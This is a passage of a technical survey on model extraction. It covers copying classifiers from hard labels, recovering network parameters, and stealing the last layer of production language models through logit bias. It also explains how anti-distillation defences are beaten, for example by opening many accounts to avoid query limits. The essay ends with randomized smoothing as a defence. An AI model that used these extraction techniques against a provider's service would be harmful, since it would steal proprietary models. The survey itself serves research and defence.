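An extractor who sees only the top label can make up for the missing scores by sending more queries. Suppose a lender approves every application with a credit index above 0.374, on a scale from 0 to 1. An extractor who sends 100 evenly spaced values sees the label change between 0.37 and 0.38, and sets the copy's cut-off at 0.375. If real applications are spread evenly over the scale, the copy is wrong on one in a thousand, which few of its buyers would notice. If the lender returned scores from a logistic model, the extractor could calculate the exact cut-off from two queries.

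Image classifiers have far more complicated boundaries, and labels can't determine every detail of them. A label from ten classes carries at most 3.3 bits, so 45,000 labels carry at most about 150,000 bits, far too few to determine 21 million parameters. But the copy only has to agree with the original on the sort of images that customers send, and much of the information it needs about those images doesn't come from the provider.

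Much of a copy's accuracy comes from pretraining. A network that has learned to recognise a thousand kinds of object already responds differently to cats and trucks, so it needs the provider's labels mainly to learn which differences matter for the task. In Oliynyk and colleagues' experiments, a small network without pretraining reached 50.4% accuracy with 1,000 labels on the provider's training images, while a pretrained ResNet-18 reached 82.3%. With 45,000 labels, the gap was only five points. The two networks also differ in design, so pretraining may not explain the whole gap, but the pattern is consistent with pretraining helping most when labels are scarce.

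Text classifiers can also be copied without their probabilities. In *Thieves on Sesame Street!* (2020), Krishna and colleagues copied services built on BERT, a language model that Google had pretrained on a large body of text. They started their copies from BERT too, and trained them on the services' answers to random sequences of words. On tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, the copies were only slightly less accurate than the originals, and withholding the probabilities made little difference.

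Hard labels also lose less information on images that fit one of the classifier's classes, such as a clear picture of a cat, because a good classifier is usually confident about them. A teapot belongs to none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so the classifier may split its score between several of them, and the label gives only the highest-scoring one. This would explain why the difference between scores and labels shrank in Sanyal and colleagues' experiments as the reference pictures improved. The pattern doesn't always hold, because classifiers can also be very confident about images that fit none of their classes.

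### When truncation costs the extractor most

Truncation reduces the copy's fidelity most when the extractor can't compensate with more queries or better images. The active-learning attack lost 13 points of fidelity at 10,000 queries but recovered them by 30,000. A provider that returns only labels and strictly limits each customer's queries might prevent an extractor from making enough queries to recover the lost fidelity, unless the extractor opens more accounts.

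Labels should also be less useful when there are many classes. A thousand labels provide an average of 100 examples per class if there are ten classes, but only five if there are 200, as with the bird species in one of Atli and colleagues' data sets. A full score vector would also show which other species the original model scored highly.

There is less evidence for classifiers with many classes. Sanyal and colleagues copied a 100-class CIFAR-100 classifier using only the labels it returned for 10 million queries. The original was 78.5% accurate. The copy reached 72.8% with CIFAR-10 photographs as reference pictures, but only 43.6% with computer-drawn shapes. That is 35 points below the original, compared with a gap of about eight points when they used drawn shapes on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They didn't train a CIFAR-100 copy on scores from the same images, so some of the loss may come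 from the images rather than the labels.

Even limiting an extractor to very few labels isn't a reliable defence. *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) set the limit at 100. A graph neural network classifies items, such as forum posts or products that people buy together, from their own features and their links to other items. It typically has an encoder, which turns each item and its surroundings into a list of numbers, and a small final part that assigns the class.

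The extractor can build the encoder without querying the provider. For large graphs, Podhajski and colleagues used an encoder with random weights, since combining each item with its neighbours already brings similar items together. They then sorted the items into 100 clusters, asked the provider to label one item near the centre of each, and trained only the final part of the model on those labels.

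The table shows the results on five data sets, along with an ordinary attack that trains the whole network on 100 randomly chosen items.

| Data set | Original | Ordinary attack | Prepared encoder and chosen queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 94.8% | 47.0% | 82.5% |
| CS | 93.9% | 73.6% | 78.4% |
| Physics | 96.0% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Photo | 93.0% | 81.2% | 86.8% |
| WikiCS | 72.5% | 61.6% | 65.5% |

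On Reddit, the random encoder alone raised accuracy from 47.0% to 76.9%, and choosing the queries added the rest of the gain. Two earlier attacks that also received the provider's internal embeddings, which reveal much more than a label, reached 77.2% and 79.9% with the same number of queries. The richer answers did improve fidelity on WikiCS, where one of these attacks produced a copy with 81.0% fidelity, compared with 73.6% from labels, but the two copies were about equally accurate.

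These results depend on the extractor having plenty of unlabelled data from the same source as the provider's, which may be hard to get for private medical or financial records. With only ten labels, the copies fell further behind. On Cora, one of three smaller data sets, a copy reached 57.7% accuracy while the original reached 83.3%. The gap was much smaller on Citeseer, where the copy reached 65.6% and the original 72.1%.

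A provider can't tell in advance what data an extractor has. If the extractor has little useful data, truncation combined with a query limit may make the copy worthless. If it has similar data, the same measures mostly slow the attack.

### Recovering the parameters

Withholding scores should protect a model's parameters better than it protects the function the model computes, because exact recovery of the parameters depends on fine numerical detail. A ReLU network of any depth is linear except at kinks, where a unit switches on or off. Jagielski and colleagues used the kinks in a network's output to recover a single hidden layer.

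In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020), Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov extended the idea to deeper networks, recovering them one layer at a time. They copied a digit classifier with 100,000 parameters using about three million queries, and the copy's outputs never differed from the original's by more than about 0.00000003.

For deeper networks, working out the sign of each unit's weights originally took time that grew exponentially with the number of units. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez and colleagues, 2024) reduced this to polynomial time and demonstrated the method on a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers of 256 units and about 1.2 million parameters. Both the exponential and polynomial methods need raw outputs at high precision, as does the attack on a single layer.

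Labels still reveal the kinks indirectly, because the boundary between two classes bends where it crosses one. Suppose a network with two inputs returns "yes" whenever

x₂ − 3 · ReLU(x₁ − 2) > 0.

When x₁ is below 2, the unit is off and the boundary is the flat line x₂ = 0. Above 2, the boundary rises by 3 for every increase of 1 in x₁. An extractor who traces the boundary using labels finds a bend at 2 and a slope of 3, which are the two numbers inside the network. In a real network, thousands of inputs and several layers make the bends much harder to find and to match to the right unit.

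Progress on this version of the problem was fast. The method in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen et al., 2024) took exponential time and could recover only tiny networks, with at most four units in two hidden layers. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab et al., Eurocrypt 2025) reported recovering nearly a million parameters from a CIFAR-10 network with 832 units in four hidden layers.

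*Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* disputes the claim that the work needed to extract a model from its labels alone grows only polynomially. In 2026, Ito and colleagues fully recovered networks from labels alone, but the layers had only 16 units, which suggests that scaling up remains difficult.

The attacks also require more knowledge and access than a typical extractor has. They apply to plain ReLU networks, and the extractor must already know the network's layout and be able to send arbitrary inputs at high precision. An image service that accepts only whole-number pixel values, or resizes every picture, makes it much harder to place an input exactly on a boundary. The largest network in these label-only experiments is about a twentieth the size of the ResNet-34 that Oliynyk and colleagues copied with 45,000 ordinary queries. Someone who only wants a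 working classifier has little reason to attempt exact recovery.

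## What changes when the model is a language model?

A language model works like a classifier that runs once for every token it writes, so a single query can return hundreds of labels. It also has far more classes, about 100,000 for GPT-4 compared with ten for most of the image classifiers in the experiments above. A provider that returns probabilities for only the five most likely tokens withholds nearly all the scores, which looks like very strong truncation.

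The attacks that recover small ReLU networks exactly don't work on language models. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* gives several reasons: an extractor can't change a token by a tiny amount to look for a kink, the attacks can't handle components such as attention, and language models are orders of magnitude larger. But in 2024, two research groups used truncated answers to learn about the last layer of commercial models.

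### What a service can return

The basic output of a language model service is text. The service usually samples each token from the model's distribution. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the most likely token, so every token in the output is a hard label.

Some services also return the top few log-probabilities at each position, and some also accept a logit bias, a number that the user adds to the logits of chosen tokens before softmax. Customers use it to block unwanted words or keep an answer within a fixed format. OpenAI allowed biases between −100 and 100 on up to 300 tokens at a time.

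A bias can change which tokens a truncated answer includes. In the earlier example with logits of 4 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 0 for "fox", the top-2 answer is "cat, dog". If the user adds 3 to the logit of "fox", the answer becomes "cat, fox".

Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) report in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* that few deployed models still expose log-probabilities, and that many providers restricted them because of the risk of extraction. Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026) likewise say in *JUDGESTEALER* that most language-model services return only free text.

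Providers also differ in whether they let users write the opening words of the model's answer, a feature called prefill. According to Libon and colleagues, DeepSeek offers it, while Anthropic removed it from Claude starting with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI and Anthropic show a summary of some models' reasoning instead of the full text. These details date quickly because providers can change their interfaces with every new model.

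### A hundred thousand numbers from four thousand

Suppose a toy model has four tokens and a hidden state of two numbers, g₁ and g₂, which the matrix W turns into these logits:

z₁ = g₁
z₂ = g₂
z₃ = g₁ + g₂
z₄ = 2g₁ − g₂

A prompt with hidden state (3, 1) produces logits of (3, 1, 4, 5), and one with hidden state (1, 2) produces (1, 2, 3, 0). In every output, the third logit is the sum of the first two, and the fourth is twice the first minus the second. Anyone who knows these relations can work out all four logits from two of them. They need three values if they have log-probabilities instead, because those give the logits only up to a shared constant.

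This model's four logits always lie on a plane within four-dimensional space. Similarly, if a full-size model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, its logits lie in a subspace of at most 4,096 dimensions, so about 4% of the logits are generally enough to determine the rest.

The relations show up in the outputs even if W is secret. Place the logits for n prompts side by side as the columns of a matrix Q. Each column is W times a hidden state, so

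Q = W · H,

where H contains the n hidden states. The rank of Q, which is the number of its columns that are linearly independent, can't exceed h, the size of the hidden state. In the toy model, a third prompt with hidden state (4, 3) has logits of (4, 3, 7, 5), which is just the sum of the first two columns. Any other third prompt would also give some combination of those two. The rank stops at 2, and that reveals the size of the hidden state.

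Once the rank stops growing, the columns of Q span the same subspace as the columns of W, but they don't determine W. For any invertible h × h matrix G, a model with the matrix W · G and hidden states G⁻¹ · g produces the same logits, so an extractor can recover W only up to an unknown G. Rescaling the weights around a ReLU unit creates the same kind of ambiguity.

Because of rounding errors, no column is an exact combination of the others, so researchers look for the point where additional dimensions become negligibly small. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* tested this method on open models with known sizes. The method gave 2,047 for a model whose hidden state has 2,048 numbers, and the correct 8,192 for the largest LLaMA model. The only clear error was for the small version of GPT-2, where it gave 757 instead of 768, and the researchers found that this model effectively uses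 only 757 dimensions.

A top-5 answer to a single prompt still gives an attacker far too little to exploit these relations, because five values can't determine 4,096 unknowns. But the logit bias let users influence which tokens an answer covered, so over many queries they could learn about any token they chose, even with a small K. Truncation would protect the last layer much better if users had no such influence.

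### What two groups recovered in 2024

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* reports results for five OpenAI models. The researchers had OpenAI's permission and deleted the data afterwards.

| Model | Size of hidden state | Cost of finding the size | Cost of recovering the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
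| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were correct but asked the researchers not to publish the last two. After the researchers allowed for the unknown G, the weights they recovered for ada and babbage differed from the real ones by less than 0.001 on average.

This layer is a small part of a model. In the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, it has 32,000 × 4,096 weights, or about 131 million, which is less than 2% of the total. The researchers saw no immediate practical use for the attack and no obvious way to extend it to deeper layers. However, the size of the hidden state is a clue to the size of the whole model, which companies often keep secret.

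At about the same time, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, used the same property to study gpt-3.5-turbo for less than $1,000. They collected nearly 6,000 full outputs and found that additional dimensions became negligible between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true number was 4,096, because designers traditionally choose powers of two and faulty outputs would make the estimate too high. From this they inferred that the model probably had around 7 billion active parameters.

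The measurement is better evidence than the guess that the hidden state's size is a power of two, since OpenAI's own babbage-002 has a hidden state of 1,536 numbers and some LLaMA models have 5,120 or 6,656. The data support an upper limit of about 4,650 on that size, but the parameter count depends on two further assumptions.

The subspace can also serve as a model's fingerprint. Finlayson and colleagues took an output from one training checkpoint of a small open model and found that it fitted that checkpoint's subspace but not those of the checkpoints just before and after. A customer could use this test to detect that a provider has replaced a model without saying so, or to catch a company selling someone else's open model in breach of its licence. Finlayson and colleagues thought these benefits outweighed the harm to providers.

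OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after they were warned about the attack in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. Lowering K would not have been enough, because the paper also describes an attack that works when a service returns only the top token's log-probability and allows just two logit-bias values. Withholding log-probabilities altogether mostly raises the cost of an attack. For a service like gpt-3.5-turbo, Finlayson and colleagues estimated that finding the subspace containing the model's outputs would cost $512 with log-probabilities and $16,384 without them.

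Removing the logit bias is more effective, since Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to obtain full outputs without it. Customers then lose a useful feature, although providers could preserve part of it by letting them list banned tokens. Providers can also refuse queries that combine a bias with log-probabilities, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. Adding noise to the logits is another option, but it can make the answers less useful.

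### Learning from K token probabilities

Most extractors want a working copy of the model, and they can use truncated answers as training data. The best evidence on how useful such data are comes from companies that distil their own models. Storing every token probability over a trillion tokens of text would take 128 petabytes with Llama 3's vocabulary, so developers often store only the top K. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues, 2025) tested how training on only the top K probabilities affects the student model.

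They trained student models with 300 million parameters on web text, using a model ten times that size as the teacher. They measured cross-entropy loss on the actual next token, where lower is better. Students trained on the text alone reached 2.81, and students also trained on the teacher's full distribution reached 2.75. The table shows the results for top-K probabilities, first unchanged and then with the leftover probability assigned to the actual next token.

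| K | Top-K probabilities as they are | Leftover given to the actual next token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.37 | 2.81 |
| 5 | 2.96 | 2.78 |
| 10 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| 20 | 2.83 | 2.76 |
| 50 | 2.80 | 2.76 |
| 100 | 2.77 | 2.75 |

With a small K, the plain method is worse than having no teacher at all. The reason is a bias in the training target. With the full distribution t, the derivative of the loss with respect to the student's logit for token i is

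pᵢ − tᵢ,

which is zero when the student's probability pᵢ equals the teacher's. If the target contains only the top K tokens, whose probabilities sum to S, the derivative becomes

S · pᵢ − tᵢ,

where tᵢ is now zero for every missing token. It vanishes when pᵢ = tᵢ / S for the tokens that remain and pᵢ = 0 for all others. For the six-class example with a top-2 answer of 0.50 and 0.30, S is 0.80, so the student learns 0.625 and 0.375. It ends up with the renormalised scores even though the provider never renormalised them.

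A student trained on top-K outputs becomes overconfident about common tokens and learns to rule out rare ones. At K = 3, the average gap between the student's confidence and its accuracy was 10.6 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for students trained on the full distribution.

An extractor who knows this can correct for it, but some corrections work badly. Dividing the leftover probability equally among the missing classes, as Yuan and colleagues did for images, fixed the overconfidence but raised the loss at K = 50 from 2.80 to 2.85. Token probabilities fall off steeply, so equal shares give most of the vocabulary far too much probability. Treating all missing tokens as one extra token lowered the loss to 2.77.

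Giving the leftover probability to the actual next token worked better still. With five probabilities per position, the number OpenAI's interface returned in early 2024, this method gained almost half the benefit of the full distribution. Much of the apparent protection at small K comes from naive training.

Anshumann and colleagues got their best results by drawing tokens at random from the teacher's full distribution instead of keeping the top K. An average of 12 different tokens per position gave a loss of 2.75, the same as full distillation, and an average of 2.4 gave 2.77. Random draws sometimes include rare tokens, and on average they include every token in the right proportion. The sampled targets pushed the student's weights in a direction 4 degrees away from that of the full distribution, compared with 58 degrees for the top 12 tokens.

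A service that returns only text can still reveal its model's next-token probabilities, because each sampled token is a random draw from them. Suppose the next token is "cat" with a probability of 0.7 and "dog" with a probability of 0.3. A service that samples returns "cat" about seven times in ten, so a copy trained on many such answers can learn both probabilities. If the service always returned the top token instead, every answer would be "cat" and would hide the 0.3 probability of "dog".

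Withholding log-probabilities therefore doesn't fully hide the distribution from someone who can repeat a prompt. They could estimate the 0.7 from a hundred answers to the cat-or-dog prompt, with a typical error of about 0.05. That is a lot of queries for one position in one text, so the provider does gain some protection, which again comes from the cost of the queries.

Loss also exaggerates the harm that truncation does to a copy's abilities, since a badly calibrated copy can still be good at many of the things an extractor wants it for. In a larger test, Anshumann and colleagues trained models with 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Plain top-12 targets gave a loss of 2.50, clearly worse than the 2.37 reached without a teacher. On a set of standard tasks, though, the top-12 student scored 56.6, against 55.6 without a teacher and 57.5 with the full distribution. When another language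 model judged the students' written answers, the top-12 student did slightly worse than the one without a teacher.

### Text alone

Returning only text is the most severe truncation a language-model service can apply, but it still gives an extractor much more information than a classifier's label does. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 16.6 bits, so a 500-token answer carries at most about 8,300 bits, compared with at most 3.3 bits for a CIFAR-10 label. Most tokens carry far less than the maximum, but a worked solution also shows the steps that led to the result.

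Text alone has been enough to train well-known copies. Stanford's Alpaca project, for example, trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 52,000 instructions and answers from GPT-3.5. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested whether a provider can make such text less useful for copying without withholding it altogether. Jiang used Qwen3-14B as the provider's model and collected its answers to 10,000 prompts about mathematics, programming and general tasks. The answers were then altered or shortened in nine ways, and a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was trained on each version.

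The table shows selected results on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The last column gives the accuracy of the provider's own answers under the same defence. All entries in that column except the first and last are calculated from the percentage losses that Jiang reports.

| Defence | Copy | Provider's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 78.4% |
| Strongest paraphrasing | 69.4% | 72.2% |
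| Wrong answers to 30% of prompts | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| Cut off after 1,024 tokens | 67.4% | 75.2% |
| Cut off after 512 tokens | 64.4% | 68.2% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 12.6% |

Most of the defences harmed honest users more than the copy. For example, cutting answers off after 512 tokens lowered the provider's score by about ten points and the copy's by about three. Removing the reasoning was the only defence that had a large effect on the copy, except in programming, where the copy's score rose from 91.5% to 93.9%. Jiang suggests that a program contains its own reasoning, so a copy can learn from the code alone.

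These results may make the defences look weaker than they are, because the student was already a capable model from the same family as the provider's. If it had little left to learn from the answers, even a good defence would barely change its score. On the other hand, Jiang's extractor sent each prompt once and trained on every answer. A more careful attacker could check the answers and discard the wrong ones, which might make the defences less effective.

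Liu and colleagues' benchmark compares defences across several text-only extraction methods. The provider's model was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and the copies started from Qwen2.5-7B. The benchmark includes three defences intended to make text harder to learn from. Antidistillation sampling steers the model towards tokens that should harm a copy's training, DOGe fine-tunes the provider's model for a similar purpose, and Trace Rewriting edits the reasoning after the model has written it.

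The results depended on how the extractor trained the copy. Antidistillation sampling weakened an attack that generates its own follow-up questions, but it had little effect on plain training or on a method that teaches the copy to prefer the provider's answers to its own. DOGe's results were similarly mixed. Trace Rewriting reduced the copies' performance more consistently, but only modestly.

The benchmark also suggests that paraphrasing lowers a copy's fidelity much more than its accuracy. Liu and colleagues had extractors paraphrase the provider's answers before training, to try to remove hidden watermarks. In one test, the copy's accuracy fell from 58.1% to 56.1%, while its fidelity score fell from 0.377 to 0.173. Jiang measured only task performance, which may be why paraphrasing seemed to achieve nothing in his experiments. Paraphrasing might therefore help a provider protect a model's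 characteristic wording, but probably not its mathematical ability.

### Hidden and summarised reasoning

Jiang's experiment can't separate the effect of removing reasoning steps from the effect of training the copy on bad answers. Deleting the working from a finished solution should leave the final answer as accurate as before, but the provider's own accuracy fell from 78.4% to 12.6%, which suggests that the procedure also lost or damaged many correct answers. The copy may have done badly for that reason, so the result is weaker support than it seems for the providers that now hide reasoning.

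Jiang's setting also differs from current services because he switched off the model's separate thinking mode, so the reasoning he removed was part of the visible answer. A commercial reasoning model can keep its reasoning out of the visible answer and still return a correct result with a short explanation. Its honest users therefore lose much less than Jiang's figures imply, but an extractor also receives correct answers. Jiang notes that an extractor could use those answers to train a copy to produce its own reasoning, which might recover part of the lost ability.

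Libon and colleagues treat summarising as part of a service's interface, alongside prefill and log-probabilities. They argue that a claim about a defence means little unless it specifies that interface. They also distinguish the number of queries an extractor can make from the number of different prompts it has, since resending a good prompt is easier than writing a new one.

The argument was tested on antidistillation sampling with 5,231 school mathematics problems. In the defence's original evaluation, it reduced the copy's accuracy by about 40% when it reduced the provider's by 20%. That evaluation assumed an extractor who sends each problem once and trains on the raw text. The defence often produces repetitive passages, and deleting them recovered much of the copy's lost accuracy. With twice as many queries as problems, the copy recovered almost completely at the three weakest of the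 five settings tested.

The defence makes more answers wrong, so honest users would also need extra queries to get a correct one. Libon and colleagues gave the extractor as many attempts as such a user would need, and at the stronger settings this was enough for a nearly complete recovery.

Prefill raised the copy's accuracy by about another five percentage points. Choosing a single ordinary word to open the answer made the rest of the text much less noisy. The same defence can therefore look effective on a service without prefill and fail on one that offers it, even when both use the same model.

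Services increasingly return a correct answer with only a summary of its reasoning, but how much this weakens a copy is largely unmeasured. None of the three 2026 evaluations measures it. Libon and colleagues didn't test summaries or log-probabilities, and the benchmark by Liu and colleagues covers rewritten reasoning but not summaries.

### Copying in practice

Providers say that others are already deliberately copying their language models. In a February 2026 memorandum to a US House committee, OpenAI alleged that the Chinese company DeepSeek had automated its access and sent queries through disguised third-party services to avoid detection. Anthropic published a statement on distillation attacks the same month. According to Libon and colleagues, extractors in the observed cases used carefully designed prompts, some aimed at particular abilities and others meant to cover a broad range of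 tasks.

These accusations come from companies that compete with the alleged extractors, but if they are accurate, they weaken the case for combining text-only answers with a limit on each customer's queries. With a limit of 1,000 answers per account, an extractor would need only 52 accounts to collect as many examples as Alpaca used.

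## Where does averaging over a neighbourhood come from?

Researchers developed neighbourhood averaging to defend models against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier err. In a classic example, a small sticker on a stop sign makes a self-driving car read it as a yield sign. Model extraction differs in that the attacker tries to learn from many of the model's ordinary answers rather than cause a wrong one. Most of the evidence about averaging, including its mathematical guarantee, comes from work on adversarial examples.

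Many early defences against adversarial examples failed soon after publication. One of them, defensive distillation, retrained a network on its own softened scores, much as an extractor trains a copy. Cao and Gong (2017), in *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*, found that a strong attack by Carlini and Wagner still succeeded every time against networks trained this way. Cao and Gong's defence leaves the network unchanged and runs it on more inputs.

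### A vote among a thousand neighbours

Cao and Gong began by using Carlini and Wagner's attacks to alter an image of a handwritten 0, making versions that the network labelled as each digit from 1 to 9. They then drew 10,000 random points from a hypercube around each altered image, which is the set of images whose pixels each differ from it by at most a fixed amount r. For most of the altered images, the network gave the majority of these points the correct label, 0. The attacks had pushed each image only just across a class boundary, so most of its neighbours were still on the correct side.

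Region-based classification uses this observation as a defence. It draws 1,000 points from the hypercube around the submitted image, runs the network on each, and returns the most common label. To choose the hypercube's size, r, Cao and Gong increased it in steps of 0.01 until accuracy on ordinary images fell below the original network's, then kept the last value before the drop. With pixel values between 0 and 1, this gave r = 0.3 for handwritten digits and 0.02 for CIFAR-10. Accuracy on ordinary test images stayed at 99.4% for the digits and 90.1% for CIFAR-10.

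On CIFAR-10, the vote cut the success rate of one of Carlini and Wagner's attacks from 100% to 2.6%. Other attacks remained much more successful. One that makes large changes to a few pixels still produced the attacker's chosen wrong label 78% of the time, and it always produced some wrong label. When Cao and Gong set the Carlini–Wagner attack to cause high-confidence mistakes, its success rate returned to 100%, although it needed about twice as much added noise.

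These attacks all targeted the underlying network, because a majority vote has no gradient for an attacker to follow. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (Sharad, Truong and colleagues, 2018) tested attacks tuned to the defence itself. One approach looks for a change to the input that works on average over the random draws. The tuned attacks defeated region-based classification and two other randomised defences, though more randomness meant that attackers needed more steps or larger changes.

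### A proof borrowed from privacy research

Testing a defence against known attacks can't rule out a better attack. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, found a way to prove that no small change could alter a prediction. They used differential privacy, a framework for publishing results from a database without revealing much about any single record. A randomised computation A is differentially private if, for any two databases d and d′ that differ in one record and any set S of results,

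P(A(d) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(d′) ∈ S) + δ.

When ε and δ are small, changing one record hardly changes the probability of any result.

The PixelDP defence treats an image as the database and its pixels as the records. It adds random noise to the image or to the output of an early layer, runs the network many times, and averages the scores. If δ is zero, an attack up to a chosen size can change each average score by at most a factor of e^ε.

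Suppose the average scores are 0.70 for "cat" and 0.25 for "dog", and ε is 0.5, so the factor is about 1.65. After the worst possible attack of the chosen size, "cat" still scores at least 0.70 / 1.65 ≈ 0.42 and "dog" at most 0.25 × 1.65 ≈ 0.41, so the label can't change. If "dog" had started at 0.26, its upper limit would be 0.43, which is above the lower limit for "cat", and there would be no guarantee. To cover attacks twice as large with the same ε, the defender has to add twice as much noise.

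Researchers often measure the size of an attack by its L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. On ImageNet, PixelDP classified 60% of test images correctly with a guarantee against attacks up to an L2 distance of 0.1. It reduced the network's ordinary accuracy by 8.5 percentage points. Lecuyer and colleagues describe it as the first defence with such a guarantee to work on a network of that size.

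PixelDP's noise limits the influence of each pixel in the submitted image. Despite its name, PixelDP provides no differential privacy for the training data, as *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning* (2019) points out, so a provider can't rely on its guarantee to protect the people whose records were used for training.

### The smoothed model

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the technique its present name and proved the best possible guarantee for Gaussian noise. Their version takes a vote on labels, as Cao and Gong did, instead of averaging scores. If h(x) is the hard label that the base model gives to x, the smoothed model is

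g(x) = the class c with the highest P(h(x + ξ) = c), where ξ ~ N(0, σ²I).

Each pixel value gets its own Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The smoothed model returns the label that the base model is most likely to give to a noisy copy of the input.

Let p_A be the probability of the most likely class and p_B that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g returns the same label for every input within an L2 distance of less than

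R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

This distance is the certified radius. Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a standard Gaussian falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For example, 90% of draws fall below 1.28, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28. By symmetry, Φ⁻¹(0.1) = −1.28.

If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64. On the usual 0 to 255 scale, an attacker limited to this distance could change one pixel value by about 163 or 1,000 values by about 5 each.

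The noise is far larger than any change the certificate covers. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so noise with σ = 0.5 moves it a distance of about 194, roughly 300 times the certified radius. Cohen and colleagues suggest that these large random changes drown out the attacker's small one.

### Why a half-space is the worst case

The proof has to hold for every base model that could have produced the same vote at x, so the case to check is the model whose label an attacker could change most easily. Suppose there are two classes, and the base model labels 90% of the noisy copies of x "cat". The attacker shifts the input by δ, which has length r, and the noisy copies shift with it. Some copies may now land in the "dog" region, but how many depends on the shape of the two regions, which can't be determined from the vote at x.

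Moving the cloud makes some points more likely and others less likely. At any point x′, the probability density changes by a factor of

exp((δ·(x′ − x) − r²/2) / σ²).

This factor depends only on how far x′ lies from x in the direction of the attacker's step. It makes points far ahead more likely and points behind less likely.

The worst base model for the defender therefore has its "cat" region where the cloud will lose the most probability. The region includes the points furthest behind x, then the next furthest, until it contains 90% of the original cloud. This makes it a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary, here at right angles to the step. Any other region containing 90% of the original cloud would leave out some points behind the boundary and include some ahead of it, so it would keep more of the cloud after the move. Statisticians call this argument the Neyman–Pearson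 lemma.

The rest of the calculation takes place along a single line. In the direction of the step, the noise is an ordinary Gaussian with standard deviation σ, so the boundary lies σ · Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 0.64 ahead of x. After a step of length r, the probability of "cat" is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ).

| Length of the step | Lowest possible probability of "cat" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 |
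| 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.38 |

"Cat" remains the majority class until the step reaches 0.64. Most base models would do better. For example, if the "dog" region consisted of two half-spaces on opposite sides of x, each containing 5% of the cloud, then after a step of 0.5 straight towards one of them, the probability of "cat" would be 0.74 instead of 0.61.

With more than two classes, the same reasoning also gives an upper limit for the runner-up, whose worst-case region is a half-space as far ahead of x as possible. The top class can lose probability while the runner-up gains it, so the formula halves the difference between them.

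No one can prove a larger radius from the votes alone, because for any step longer than R there is some base model with the same votes whose label changes. The proof also makes no assumptions about how the base model works, so it applies to neural networks large enough for ImageNet, which other certification methods couldn't handle in 2019.

### From the formula to an answer

A defender can't calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so has to estimate it by sampling. To choose a label, Cohen and colleagues' algorithm makes n noisy copies of the input, runs the base model on each and counts the labels. It then tests whether the most common label's lead over the second most common could be due to chance. If so, the algorithm abstains, returning no label.

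In the experiments, the algorithm had at most a 0.1% chance of returning a label other than the smoothed model's true one. It would not return a label if 100 copies split 60 to 40, because 100 tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 6% of the time. It would return a label for a split of 70 to 30, because 100 tosses would split at least that unevenly less than once in 10,000 tries.

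To certify a radius, the algorithm uses 100 copies to pick the likely top class, then 100,000 fresh copies to estimate how often that class comes up. Reusing the first batch would overestimate the share of a class that led it by luck. The algorithm then replaces the observed share with a lower confidence bound, p_A, which the true probability is very likely to exceed. It assigns all the remaining probability to the runner-up, so the radius becomes σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

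In the earlier example, the classifier labelled 930 of 1,000 noisy photographs "cat". The observed share is 0.93, but the lower bound at 99.9% confidence is about 0.90. With σ = 0.5, that lower bound gives the radius of 0.64 calculated above.

The number of copies also limits the radius, even when the vote is unanimous. The table shows the largest radius a defender can certify at σ = 0.5 with 99.9% confidence.

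| Noisy copies, all "cat" | Lower bound on p_A | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |

A thousand times as much computing makes the radius only about two and a half times as large.

The guarantee doesn't cover abstentions. An attacker who can't produce a wrong label within the certified radius may still find an input where the vote is nearly tied, and so force the model to give no answer.

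### What smoothing costs

The most direct drawback is the extra computing. Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds to label an ImageNet picture using 100 noisy copies, 15 seconds using 10,000, and 110 seconds to certify a radius.

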